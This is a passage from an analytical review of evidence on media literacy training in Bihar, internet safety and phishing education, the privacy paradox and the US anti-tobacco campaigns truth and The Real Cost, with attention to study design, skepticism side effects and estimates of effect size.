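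It would not explain why some people got worse. Partisan content is a more likely cause, since the interviewers in Gaya had just debunked political stories during a heated campaign. Guess and colleagues tested their tips, which did not single out any party's stories, in India during the same election. They found no consistent sign that the effect depended on whether a headline suited the reader's party. This suggests that the debunking, rather than the training in how to check a claim, provoked BJP supporters. Badrinathan's main comparison by party can't confirm this, because it combines people who saw pro-BJP stories debunked with those who saw anti-BJP stories debunked.

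In the school trial, the effects did not differ by party. However, the researchers had to guess each household's party from how its caste group usually voted, and they report this comparison for the first survey, which included no political claims.

The setting may have mattered too. During the election, campaigners and officials knocked on doors in Gaya several times a day, so another visitor with a political message may have made little impression. The students, by contrast, attended an official course in a library with other children from their village. More than 95% of the parents surveyed said they would enroll their children again. To test the effects of the number of sessions and the political content separately, researchers could give some classes one session and others four, and use political examples in only half of each group.

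### Discernment and general skepticism

In the first survey after the Bihar course, students had become slightly more doubtful of true claims as well as false ones. Any lesson that warns people about a whole class of messages, such as those written by AI, could have the same side effect. This effect is easy to miss, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose students judge whether headlines are true before and after one of two lessons. The first lesson teaches them to recognize false headlines, and the second only makes them suspicious. The last column applies their answers to 100 stories, 10 of them false.

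| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Gap | Mistakes in 100 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 23 |
| After the lesson in recognition | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 21 |
| After the lesson in suspicion | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 39 |

A test with only false headlines would give the two lessons the same score. Yet the suspicious students now make far more mistakes than before, because most of the stories they read are true and they reject 36 of those 90. Counting correct answers can also mislead. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out that someone who believes everything can get the same score as someone who believes nothing. In Badrinathan's trial, rejecting every story would have scored 12 out of 14. Even training that only made people suspicious should therefore have raised their scores, which makes the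 null result more discouraging than it looks.

The gap in the table is better than either of those scores, but it isn't perfect. Altay and Pfänder warn in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation* that it mixes ability with suspicion. They recommend signal detection theory, which assumes that each headline seems more or less plausible and that a reader believes those above some threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart true and false headlines are in plausibility, and the threshold is how plausible a headline must seem before the reader accepts it. To calculate sensitivity, researchers convert both percentages into positions on a bell curve (z-scores) and subtract:

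sensitivity = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed)

Suppose a trusting class believes 95% of true headlines and 70% of false ones. The gap is 25 points, and the sensitivity is 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.1. If the students only raise their threshold for believing a headline, they might believe 85% of true headlines and 47% of false ones. The gap grows to 38 points, but the students are no better at telling true from false, because the sensitivity is 1.04 − (−0.08), still about 1.1.

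This matters in Bihar, where students started out believing nearly all the true claims and many of the false ones. If the course had only made them more suspicious, the gap between their belief in true and false claims could still have widened, but their belief in true claims should also have clearly fallen. Four months after the course, it was only 0.06 standard deviations lower for health and 0.01 lower for politics, and either difference could be due to chance. Most of the gain was therefore probably real discernment. The health result alone would be less convincing, because the true claims in the first survey were familiar ones that even a suspicious student might accept, such as that smoking causes lung cancer.

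### How common the side effect is

The strongest warning about general skepticism comes from online experiments in 2022 with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news about misinformation, then rated three true statements and two invented ones. In the United States and in Poland, four of the six versions of the posts made people more doubtful of the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale. In Hong Kong, the posts had no significant effect on belief in true or invented statements. The researchers argued that a small loss of belief in true information could outweigh the benefits, because people see far more accurate news than false news.

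Ordinary media literacy tips, which cover spotting false news, did not significantly increase doubt about true statements in either the United States or Poland. Tips about recognizing biased news did increase it, although the researchers had designed this new version to protect belief in accurate reporting. Neither version improved discernment. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, both the harm and the benefits had disappeared.

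Other studies have found that ordinary tips also make people doubt accurate news. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports a 2024 trial in which tips made US adults more doubtful of both accurate and inaccurate news about cancer. In the study by Guess and colleagues, tips reduced belief in mainstream headlines about a quarter as much as belief in false ones in the United States, and just over half as much in the online sample from India. The drop for mainstream headlines was no longer measurable a few weeks later. Using Americans' browsing records, the researchers estimated that the tips would slightly improve people's overall judgment of the news they actually read, raising the share of stories judged correctly from 62.9% to 64.6%.

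Moore and Hancock (2022) describe a likely mechanism in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*. People usually assume that others are telling the truth, which makes them good at recognizing true messages and bad at recognizing lies. Making people suspicious of a speaker can reverse this pattern without teaching them how to spot a lie.

The main reply to these worries comes from research on inoculation, in which people see the tricks of misinformation in a game or video before they meet them in real life. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) re-analyzed 33 such experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, and neither made them more suspicious in general. Stafford explains in *Helping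 people spot misinformation* that this rebuts an earlier re-analysis of only eight studies.

But another team reached the opposite conclusion after pooling individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. They found that neither inoculation nor media literacy training improved people's ability to tell true from false, and that both made people readier to call any item false. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) also found that a well-known inoculation game did not help people distinguish true Indian headlines from false ones. Skills learned from one country's news may not transfer to another's.

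A trial in Hungary offers some evidence that a short lesson can avoid the problem. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* reports that people who had taken part four weeks earlier were less likely than a control group to believe false political news, while their belief in real news had not changed. The improvement in discernment was small and statistically fragile, since it passed the usual significance test but a Bayesian test favored no improvement by about four to one.

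The largest overall estimates are the least credible. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* reports average effects of 0.76 standard deviations on discernment and 1.04 on sharing. The effect on sharing is about five times what six hours of teaching achieved in Bihar, and Guess and colleagues found no clear effect on willingness to share false news. Studies that found no effect may be missing from the published record, a possibility the American Psychological Association (APA) raises for research on health literacy lessons in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

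Whether extra skepticism does harm depends on what people believed before the lesson. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay (2025) of studies in 40 countries, found that people already rate true news as much more accurate than false news and are slightly more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. Most of these people would gain little from a lesson that makes them more suspicious. The students in Bihar, by contrast, trusted almost everything. Amar and colleagues consider a little extra doubt an acceptable tradeoff there, noting that even prominent Indian news outlets have broadcast fabricated stories, such as video game footage presented as real combat during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan.

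## Evaluations of online privacy and internet safety education

Unlike media literacy lessons, internet safety lessons mainly teach children how to behave online, including what to post, whom to trust, which privacy settings to choose and when to tell an adult. Google's program Be Internet Awesome, for children aged 8 to 12, has five lessons on sharing with care, spotting fakes, protecting passwords, being kind and asking for help. The older American program i-SAFE also covered computer viruses, sexual predators and illegal downloads.

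Schools adopted internet safety lessons long before anyone knew whether they worked. A 2008 US law requires schools that receive federal money for internet access to teach appropriate online behavior, and in a 2010 survey almost half of young Americans said they had received internet safety education at school. Yet *A Systematic Review of Effective Youth Prevention Education* (Jones, Mitchell and Walsh, 2014) criticized developers for failing, after two decades, to test their programs rigorously or define which behaviors they wanted to change. A 2006 evaluation of i-SAFE was presented as the first rigorous study in the field. More than a decade later, an evaluation of Be Internet Awesome reported that its researchers knew of no earlier rigorous study.

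### What students learned and what they did

*I-SAFE Evaluation* (Chibnall, Wallace and colleagues, 2006) followed more than 2,000 American students in grades five to eight. Twelve schools taught the i-SAFE lessons and six did not, and both groups of students answered an online survey six times over nine months. The schools were not randomly assigned, but the repeated surveys could show whether what students learned faded, which most school studies can't.

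Students who took i-SAFE scored higher than the comparison group on all seven scales of knowledge and perceived risk, although they had started level or behind on six. Some gains shrank after the lessons ended, but most of the advantage remained at the last survey. Answers on one scale ranged from "nothing at all" to "a lot", so it seems to have measured how much students thought they knew.

Students who took the course behaved no differently online from those who didn't. They did as many risky things, were equally wary of giving personal information to people they had met online, and revealed as much about themselves in their email addresses and screen names. They also talked about internet safety no more often, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to change a norm, because students who don't discuss a rule have fewer chances to learn that their friends accept it.

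As planned, the trial of Be Internet Awesome had a stronger design. In the 2018–19 school year, researchers paired similar US elementary schools and randomly chose one of each pair to teach the program. After several schools dropped out or lost track of students' identification numbers, 14 schools and 1,072 students remained. Six to twelve weeks after the lessons, students in the program schools had about twice the odds of knowing what "catfishing" and "digital footprint" mean and of recognizing a safe website. If half the students in the other schools knew a term, twice the odds would mean two thirds of the program students knew it. Program students were also more confident that they knew what to do if someone was mean to them online.

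The researchers found no effect on four privacy habits, such as checking the settings of a new account, or on harassment, civility or asking parents for help. But the trial was small and lost some of the benefit of randomization. Students in the program schools owned more phones and knew more of the vocabulary at the start, and two of the control schools taught other internet safety lessons during the trial. The analysis adjusted for students' earlier answers, but the trial could easily have missed a modest change in behavior.

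In Australia, police officers teach a program called ThinkUKnow in a single session of 60 to 90 minutes. Alderman, Ariel and Harinam (2023), in *Can a police‑delivered intervention improve children's online safety?*, randomly assigned about 100 school classes to answer a survey either just before or just after the session. In years five and six, students who had taken the session answered 80% of the online safety questions correctly, compared with 73% for students who had not. In years seven and eight, the figures were 79% and 74%.

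Intentions changed much less. The younger students said they were slightly more likely to protect themselves online (5.23 against 5.05 on a six-point scale), while the older students' answers did not change significantly. Neither group became less willing to bully someone online. Both said they were more likely to report abuse to the police, but not to a parent or another adult. Alderman and colleagues suspect that the students gave this answer because a uniformed officer had just spent an hour with them.

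| Program | Time of last survey | Knowledge | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-SAFE (18 US schools, not randomized) | End of a nine-month study | Higher on all seven scales | No difference on four scales |
| Be Internet Awesome (14 US schools) | 6 to 12 weeks after the lessons | Higher on three of five questions | No difference in privacy habits, harassment, civility or asking parents for help |
| ThinkUKnow (about 100 Australian classes) | Same day | Higher for online safety | Not measured; few intentions changed |

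None of the three studies measured a norm. The Be Internet Awesome survey, for example, included a question about how risky it is to share passwords with friends, but none about whether friends expect it. If a group of ten-year-olds treats sharing passwords as a sign of trust, a child who has learned that it is dangerous still has to explain to a friend why she won't do it.

### Why behavior may not have changed

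These null results are partly due to most of the children already behaving well. In the i-SAFE study, few students did anything risky even before the lessons, and the program group already gave the safe answer to 81% of the questions about email addresses and screen names. Many of the students in the Be Internet Awesome trial were too young to be posting anything. The London School of Economics' more recent *Common Sense Digital Citizenship Curriculum Evaluation Report* lists the same "ceiling effect" among its limitations. A lesson can't do much to reduce behavior that is already rare, so the null results are weaker evidence of failure than they first appear.

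They do raise the question of why schools taught these children these lessons. Jones and colleagues argue that developers based much of the content on dramatic cases from the news or from police officers, instead of on the causes that research had identified. *A Content Analysis of Youth Internet Safety Programs* (Jones, Mitchell and Walsh, 2014), a companion study of four programs, found that the same messages had spread from program to program without a clear reason to expect them to work.

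Teaching methods may also matter. Jones and colleagues had almost no good trials of internet safety lessons to draw on, so they reviewed 31 meta-analyses of other prevention programs for young people, on subjects such as drugs, violence and risky sex. Of the 13 that compared lectures with active lessons, in which students practice a skill or act out a situation, 12 found that the active lessons worked better. All three that compared single sessions with longer programs found that single sessions did worse. Beyond a single session, extra length made little consistent difference. Five of the eight meta-analyses that compared programs of up to about 12 sessions with longer ones found no difference.

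By these standards, ThinkUKnow's single session was unpromising, and i-SAFE's teachers had too little time to teach the course as intended and often lectured instead. Be Internet Awesome fits this theory less well. It had five lessons with role-play, group discussions and games, but produced no measurable change in behavior. What works against drugs also may not work online. The longer course in Bihar had effects that lasted for months, but on how participants judged claims rather than on how they behaved online.

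### False confidence and other possible harm

Alderman and colleagues checked for harmful effects because earlier police-led programs in schools had sometimes caused them, and they found none. But in another trial, the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies behavioral research to public policy, found that students reported insulting or excluding people online more often after a school program called Digital Compass.

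The evaluators attribute the result to the program teaching students to recognize such behavior. A teenager might report leaving a classmate out of a group chat only after learning that it counts as exclusion. Students said much the same in interviews after the trial. This explanation may well be right, but students who have just taken a course on good behavior are not the most reliable judges of whether it made them behave worse. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, lists outcomes such as empathy, self-reflection and moral judgment, but does not include norms.

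The Be Internet Awesome trial contains a similar hint. After the lessons, students in the program schools had about twice the odds of reporting that they had harassed someone online in the past month. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and it could reflect chance, greater awareness or differences between the schools. Researchers would need a second source, such as reports from classmates or the messages themselves, to tell whether students were reporting more honestly or behaving worse.

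False confidence is a subtler risk. Students in the same trial became surer that they could handle trouble online, yet acted no more cautiously and were no more likely to ask a parent for help. Their confidence was justified if the lessons taught them something useful, but otherwise they may have become readier to enter situations they couldn't manage. The trial can't show which happened, because the researchers measured confidence only by asking students about it. They could also have shown students a realistic scam and compared each student's confidence with whether they fell for it.

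### Friends' addresses for a pizza

Well-informed adults also act against their stated concerns about privacy, so children's inexperience can't fully explain why knowledge has so little effect on behavior. Researchers call this gap between concern and behavior the privacy paradox. One of the best-known demonstrations comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where a project begun in 2014 offered undergraduates $100 in bitcoin. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment built into the sign-up process, which thousands of students completed.

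The students stated their privacy preferences, and the researchers asked them for their friends' email addresses. The researchers promised some students, chosen at random, a free pizza for supplying the addresses. Students could protect their friends by entering addresses that did not work, but the offer of pizza sharply reduced the share who did so.

The students also had to choose a digital wallet, the software that would hold their bitcoin. Wallets differed in how much they revealed to companies, the government and the public. The researchers randomly varied the order of the options, and this trivial change affected which wallet students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy also made students more willing to give it up, and explaining the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences. Athey and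 colleagues conclude that "notice and choice", the policy of telling people how a company uses their data and letting them decide, is unlikely to protect anyone.

This is discouraging for privacy campaigns that rely on information, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people are unconcerned about privacy. They may care but lack usable choices. Someone who wants a private wallet has to compare technical features that few people understand, and may reasonably give up and take the first one listed. The order of the list can't show which explanation is right, because someone who doesn't care about privacy would also take the first option. *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* notes that academics and policy makers still disagree about how privacy concerns affect what people share.

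The pizza result is also less damning than it sounds, because a student can care about government surveillance and still see little harm in giving a university project the address of a friend down the hall. Whether the friends would have minded is a question about an injunctive norm. If most MIT students thought it was fine to pass on a friend's address for a pizza they could share with the friend, those who did so didn't violate their group's norm.

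Children may lack usable choices too. Nearly every internet safety program tells them to report problems to an adult, but in studies, many young people doubt this will help, and some who have tried it say it changed nothing or made things worse. Repeating this advice in more lessons won't solve that problem. Training parents and teachers to respond better might, and so might an app that makes the private setting the default. A better default could protect children without changing their beliefs, so it would not create a norm.

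### Phishing training in a hospital system

A phishing email tricks people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send fake ones to their staff and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Unlike school evaluations, these exercises show researchers what people do when they don't know they are being tested. The subjects are adult employees, so the results apply only indirectly to teenagers.

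*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a randomized trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. In each of the trial's eight active months in 2023, every employee received one of ten simulated phishing emails. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw a lesson. It was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or tailored to the email that had fooled them.

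Averaged over the ten emails, about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups. The 1.7-percentage-point difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences between emails.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group who clicked | Training groups who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
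| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

(The last column is the simple average of the four training groups.)

With figures like these, an employer without a control group could badly misjudge its training. If it sent the email about vacation policy in January and the one about Outlook passwords in June, the click rate would fall from about 31% to 2%, and the training would appear to have almost eliminated the problem. Ho and colleagues point out that some earlier studies reported improvement over time without a true control group.

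One reason for the small effect is that only people who clicked saw a lesson, so most received none in a typical month. Some staff who avoided the early emails clicked on later ones, and by the end of the trial 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Because the 1.7 points measure the effect of the whole policy, including on people who saw no lesson, the effect on those who saw one may have been larger. But few of them paid attention. More than half of the lessons lasted less than ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter.

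Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, while those who completed several static lessons were more likely to click. Neither comparison was randomized, and employees could complete several lessons only if they kept clicking. Employees who had taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier, although this comparison was not randomized either.

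Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, which followed 14,000 employees of another organization for 15 months. People who received training after clicking were more likely to click again than people who received none. False confidence could explain this, but so could other reactions to the training page. In a smaller follow-up by the same team, training slightly reduced clicks, but emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well. The benefit may therefore have come from the reminder rather than the lesson's content.

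Mindfulness training, which encourages people to stop and think about a request before acting on it, might do better. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment with 355 students, faculty and staff at a university, in which this training made people less likely to fall for phishing than either lessons in rules or no training. The trial was about one fiftieth the size of the one in San Diego, so the result needs a larger test.

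The hospital trial recorded clicks and the time employees spent on each lesson, but did not measure norms. Employees saw the lesson privately, on a web page, after making a mistake, so it gave them no reason to think that their colleagues had become more careful or expected them to be. An employer could test a more social approach by telling randomly chosen departments how many of their members report suspicious emails, then measuring perceived norms as well as clicks.

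## National anti-tobacco campaigns followed through youth surveys

A national television campaign reaches teenagers and their friends at the same time, so it has a better chance of changing a norm than a lesson that one person reads alone. It is also harder to evaluate, because there is no obvious control group. Researchers studying two American campaigns, "truth" and The Real Cost, have mostly compared places and people that saw more of the advertising with those that saw less.

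### Attacking the industry

The first truth advertisements ran in Florida in 1998. The American Legacy Foundation, created through a legal settlement between the tobacco companies and 46 US states, launched a national version in February 2000.

The truth campaign's advertisements attacked tobacco companies rather than telling teenagers not to smoke. They used the industry's own past statements to show how it had marketed cigarettes and obscured their harm. In "Body Bags", young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent one day's deaths from tobacco. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates prevention programs, the foundation wanted truth to be a youth brand like Nike or Sprite. This approach seems less likely than a lecture to cause reactance, because a teenager can rebel by refusing a cigarette.

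The campaign was national, but some of the country's 210 television markets received much more of it than others. *Truth or consequences*, a conference abstract about the campaign, attributes this to uneven cable coverage, which left rural teenagers with fewer chances to see the advertisements. The foundation later bought time on local broadcast channels in 41 markets to fill the gap. *Increasing youths' exposure to a tobacco prevention media campaign* (Duke, Vallone and colleagues, 2009) compared eight markets that got extra advertising with eight that got less than the national average. In the rural markets with extra advertising, awareness of the campaign rose from 40% to about 70%, according to the review *Pro-tobacco marketing and anti-tobacco campaigns aimed at vulnerable populations*.

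The uneven coverage was useful to researchers because cable companies don't decide where to lay cable based on how strongly a town opposes smoking. But rural areas saw less of the campaign, and teenagers there already smoked more than others, so even a useless campaign could have appeared to work.

### The campaign's share of the decline

Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*, used these differences in dose to estimate the campaign's effect. They used data from Monitoring the Future, an annual spring survey of about 50,000 students in grades 8, 10 and 12. For each student surveyed from 2000 to 2002, they added up the campaign's gross rating points in the local television market since the launch. Students surveyed from 1997 to 1999 were given a dose of zero. They then tested whether students with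 a higher dose were less likely to have smoked in the past 30 days, adjusting for family background, local income, cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control.

Between 1999 and 2002, the share of students who smoked fell 7.3 percentage points, from 25.3% to 18.0%. Farrelly and colleagues credit the truth campaign with about 22% of that drop, or 1.6 points. They estimate that most of the decline would have happened without the campaign, with smoking falling to 19.6%. An effect of 1.6 points means that the campaign kept about one student in 60 from smoking, or roughly 300,000 young people nationwide, which is a large benefit for an advertising campaign.

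The timing is consistent with a real effect. CrimeSolutions notes that smoking was already falling by 3.2% a year before the launch, and fell by 6.8% a year afterward. The estimated effect was small in spring 2000, when the campaign was only a few months old, and clear by 2001. But the analysis compared different students each year, and its adjustments may not have removed every difference between rural and urban areas. Three of the researchers later warned in another study that uneven coverage of this kind can create a false link between advertising and smoking. Cheryl Healton, one of the five researchers who did the original analysis, headed the foundation that ran the campaign.

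In a second study, *The Influence of the National truth® Campaign on Smoking Initiation*, Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009) used annual interviews from 1997 to 2004 with the same 8,904 people, who were 12 to 17 at the start. The risk of trying a first cigarette was 20% lower (a relative risk of 0.80) for every 10,000 gross rating points accumulated in a person's market, which is equal to 100 viewings for the average member of the audience. Among 20-year-olds who had never smoked, 6.8% tried a cigarette, compared with an estimated 8.5% without the campaign.

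Adding up such differences across ages and years, the researchers estimated that the truth campaign had kept about 450,000 young people from trying smoking by the end of 2004. CrimeSolutions describes them as "fewer smokers", but the study counted people who would have tried a cigarette, many of whom would never have smoked regularly. The dose measure also has a weakness, because accumulated points can only rise. A high total partly reflects a later interview, when other anti-smoking measures had also had more time to work. The researchers adjusted for cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control, but could not adjust for everything that changed over those years.

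### When chance decided which towns saw more

The foundation also had a chance to test the truth campaign with a much stronger design. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) describes a study of about 35,000 students in seven communities. The researchers matched similar communities and randomly chose which would receive extra truth advertising. In two communities, the amount of truth advertising rose to the national average or slightly above.

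The experiment found no significant differences between communities in any smoking-related outcome. The paper gives this result one paragraph in its methods section, but it deserves more attention because the experiment is the closest thing to a randomized trial of the truth campaign. The result isn't strong evidence that the campaign failed, because chance differences between only seven communities could have hidden a real effect. The extra advertising also barely changed how many students said they had seen the campaign, so the communities may have differed much less in actual exposure than the advertising records suggest.

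The researchers therefore compared individual students by what they remembered. Students who said in two surveys that they saw truth advertisements at least "often" had 25% lower odds of becoming current smokers than students who rarely or never saw them. But fewer than half of the original students completed all three surveys, and smokers were more likely to drop out. Davis and colleagues gave more weight to students who resembled the dropouts, which helps only if those students responded to the campaign in the same way as the dropouts. Adjusting for risk-taking, friends who smoke and earlier intentions also reduces the recall problem in this comparison but can't remove it.

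### The Real Cost and first cigarettes

The FDA launched The Real Cost in February 2014. Its advertisements focused on how smoking harms the smoker, including damage to skin and teeth, addiction and exposure to toxic chemicals, and mostly did not discuss tobacco companies. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) followed a national sample aged 11 to 16, first interviewed between November 2013 and March 2014. The analysis covered 5,185 youths who had never smoked, with follow-up surveys until March 2016.

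At each follow-up, the young people watched the recent advertisements and rated how often they had seen each one, from 0 (never) to 4 (very often). The researchers counted a total of 4 or more as high exposure. Young people with high exposure had 30% lower odds of trying a cigarette for the first time than those with low exposure (odds ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.91).

Showing people the actual advertisements makes false memories less likely, but it doesn't make exposure random. Cautious teenagers might be more likely to notice warnings, so the researchers also checked whether those with high exposure were less likely to try marijuana, which the campaign didn't mention. They found no such difference, which makes general caution a less likely explanation. A specific dislike of cigarettes could still have made some teenagers both notice the advertisements and avoid smoking.

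A later analysis, *Impact of The Real Cost Media Campaign on Youth Smoking Initiation* (2019), dealt with the recall problem more directly by measuring exposure in target rating points, which are gross rating points for the intended age group. Every 3,500 points between surveys, or 35 viewings by the average teenager, was associated with a 30% lower risk of starting to smoke. Results based on teenagers' recall were similar. This agreement is the best evidence for The Real Cost, because advertising records and teenagers' memories are likely to be wrong in different ways. The study estimates that the campaign kept between 380,000 and 587,000 young people from starting to smoke.

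The FDA also paid for a randomized test of a related campaign against smokeless tobacco, such as chewing tobacco and snuff. *"The Real Cost" Smokeless campaign* (Farrelly, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 15 media markets to receive the advertisements and 15 to go without, then followed 2,200 mostly rural boys for three years. Among boys aged 14 to 16 at the start, agreement with four of the 11 statements the campaign promoted rose more in the campaign markets. For instance, the share who thought they would be unable to stop using smokeless tobacco rose by 10.1 percentage points more than in the other markets. Boys aged 11 to 13 did not change measurably.

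Across all the boys, the difference shrank in the later surveys because those in the other markets gradually caught up, which doesn't necessarily mean that boys in the campaign markets forgot what they had learned. Every boy, including those in the control group, watched the campaign's videos during the follow-up surveys. The trial was too small to detect a change in tobacco use, and a boy's beliefs about addiction are easier to change than whether he accepts tobacco from a friend.

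### From 3,408 teenagers to 444,252

The FDA extended The Real Cost to e-cigarettes in 2018. MacMonegle and colleagues studied this campaign among 3,408 young people who had never vaped when first surveyed in late 2023. Each rated how often they had seen four advertisements, which gave a score from 0 to 16. By the following summer, the probability of having started to vape was 6% lower for every additional point. Someone who had seen one advertisement "very often" and the others never would have been about 22% less likely to start than someone who had seen none.

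The researchers estimate that the campaign kept 444,252 young Americans from starting to vape (95% confidence interval 73,639 to 814,866). The figure has to come from a model because nobody can count the people who would have started but didn't. In the earlier cigarette study, Farrelly and colleagues estimated what share of young people of each age would start smoking given the campaign exposure those young people reported, and what share would have started if everyone had seen little or none of the campaign. They multiplied the difference by the number of nonsmokers of that age in the country and added up the results.

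A small effect per point of exposure can add up to a large national total. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 million young people have never vaped, their average exposure score is 5, and 6% of them start within a year. For simplicity, the example assumes everyone has the average score.

| Assumed reduction per point | Would have started without the campaign | Difference | Number kept from starting |
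|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3% | 0.3 points | 62,000 |
| 6% | 8.2% | 2.2 points | 435,000 |
| 10% | 10.2% | 4.2 points | 832,000 |

In this example, a sample of 3,408 would include only about 200 who started vaping, and each person surveyed would represent nearly 6,000 others. If a few dozen people had answered differently, the total could change by hundreds of thousands. The real confidence interval is wide for the same reason. It excludes zero, but "between 70,000 and 800,000" is a fairer summary than an exact six-digit figure.

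Even that range covers only sampling error. It assumes that the advertisements caused the whole difference between teenagers with high and low scores. It also counts teenagers as prevented from starting if they had not started by the follow-up survey, less than a year after the first, though some may have started later.

The cigarette study gives a much narrower range for its own total of about 348,000, from 331,825 to 365,168. This range is hard to believe, because the study's confidence interval for the effect runs from a 9% to a 45% reduction in the odds of starting to smoke. Accounting for that uncertainty would make the range many times wider.

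### Who did the evaluations

In June 2026, the *American Journal of Preventive Medicine* published a special issue of 12 papers on the campaigns. Agency scientists and outside researchers wrote the papers, and the acting director of the FDA's tobacco center added a commentary (FDA, 2026). In its announcement, the FDA also estimates that the vaping campaign prevented more than $42 million in sales of illegal e-cigarettes. This figure is based on the estimate of 444,252 people, at about $95 per person, so its range should be just as wide, from about $7 million to $77 million. The announcement gives no range for either number.

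Two papers in the issue show who sees the advertisements. *Examining youth awareness of the real cost campaigns* (Siegel, Malo and colleagues, 2026) found that 75% of young people had seen at least one of the vaping advertisements, and 45% had seen one about cigarettes. *Digital and social media platform use and awareness of "the real cost"* (Guillory, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that young people who had vaped used more digital media, and that heavier media users saw more of the campaign. If this were the only bias, the advertisements would look less effective than they are, because they would mostly reach people already at risk. But selective memory could bias the result the other way.

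FDA scientists also co-wrote the study behind the 444,252 estimate, according to the agency's news release. An agency that must justify its budget benefits from a large number, though this doesn't make the estimate wrong, and the FDA had good reason to pay for an evaluation. The agency also tends to choose the flattering number in its public statements. For example, the same release says the cigarette campaign prevented "up to 587,000" young people from starting to smoke, which is the top of the published range.

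Outside researchers have been less positive. *Population-level impact of 'The Real Cost' campaign on youth smoking risk perceptions* (Aldukhail, Alabdulkarim and Agaku, 2023) analyzed answers from 53,738 students surveyed between 2018 and 2020. Students who had seen or heard of the campaign had 1.6 times the odds of thinking occasional smoking is harmful. But among students who had never smoked, those who knew of the campaign also had 1.42 times the odds of being at least slightly curious about cigarettes.

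The Real Cost may have made students more curious about cigarettes, or curious students may pay more attention to anything about cigarettes. Each student answered only once, so the survey can't show whether the curiosity or the exposure to the campaign came first. The size of the association is also uncertain, because the published confidence interval (1.09 to 1.50) doesn't fit the estimate of 1.42, which suggests an error in one of the numbers. The finding is a reason to ask about curiosity before and after a campaign, but it is weak evidence that The Real Cost did harm.

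### Whether the effect lasted

Most of these studies measured smoking while the advertisements were still running or soon afterward. In *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021) checked whether students who were in their last year of high school between 2001 and 2015, at about age 18, had started smoking one or two years later. To measure exposure, they added up a year of gross rating points for the truth campaign and for state campaigns in each student's television market, then divided the students into four groups.

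| Advertising at age 18 | Relative risk of starting to smoke | Relative risk of starting to smoke daily |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 (comparison group) | 1 (comparison group) |
| Second quarter | 0.89 (0.56–1.41) | 1.30 (0.95–1.78) |
| Third quarter | 1.20 (0.78–1.84) | 1.29 (0.94–1.77) |
| Highest quarter | 1.29 (0.86–1.92) | 1.08 (0.78–1.51) |

(Values below 1 favor the campaigns. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.)

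Colston and colleagues found no link between exposure to anti-tobacco campaigns at 18 and later smoking. In most of the estimates, greater exposure went with more smoking, although all of the estimates could be due to chance. Only 4.5% of the 7,502 students who had never smoked started during the study, so the estimates are imprecise. The campaigns could still have reduced smoking by up to 14% in the markets with the most advertising, or daily smoking by up to 22%.

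The researchers suspect that the campaigns did work for a while but the effects faded. They also suggest that advertisements for younger teenagers may not influence 19-year-olds, especially when many have just left home and are trying new things. Another explanation they suggest is that, by the later years of the study, young people smoked less and had moved from television to streaming and social media.

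Some of these problems come from gross rating points, which measure average exposure across a market, not what any one person saw. One student in a high-dose city may watch television every night while another has no television, and averaging over them makes a real effect look smaller. The measure also excluded online advertisements and campaigns such as The Real Cost. It covered people of all ages, although many state advertisements were for adults, and it left out everything students saw between the two surveys. Longer studies that relied on young people's memories have tended to find lasting benefits. But self-reported exposure is also biased, so this contrast doesn't prove that the rating points were the problem.

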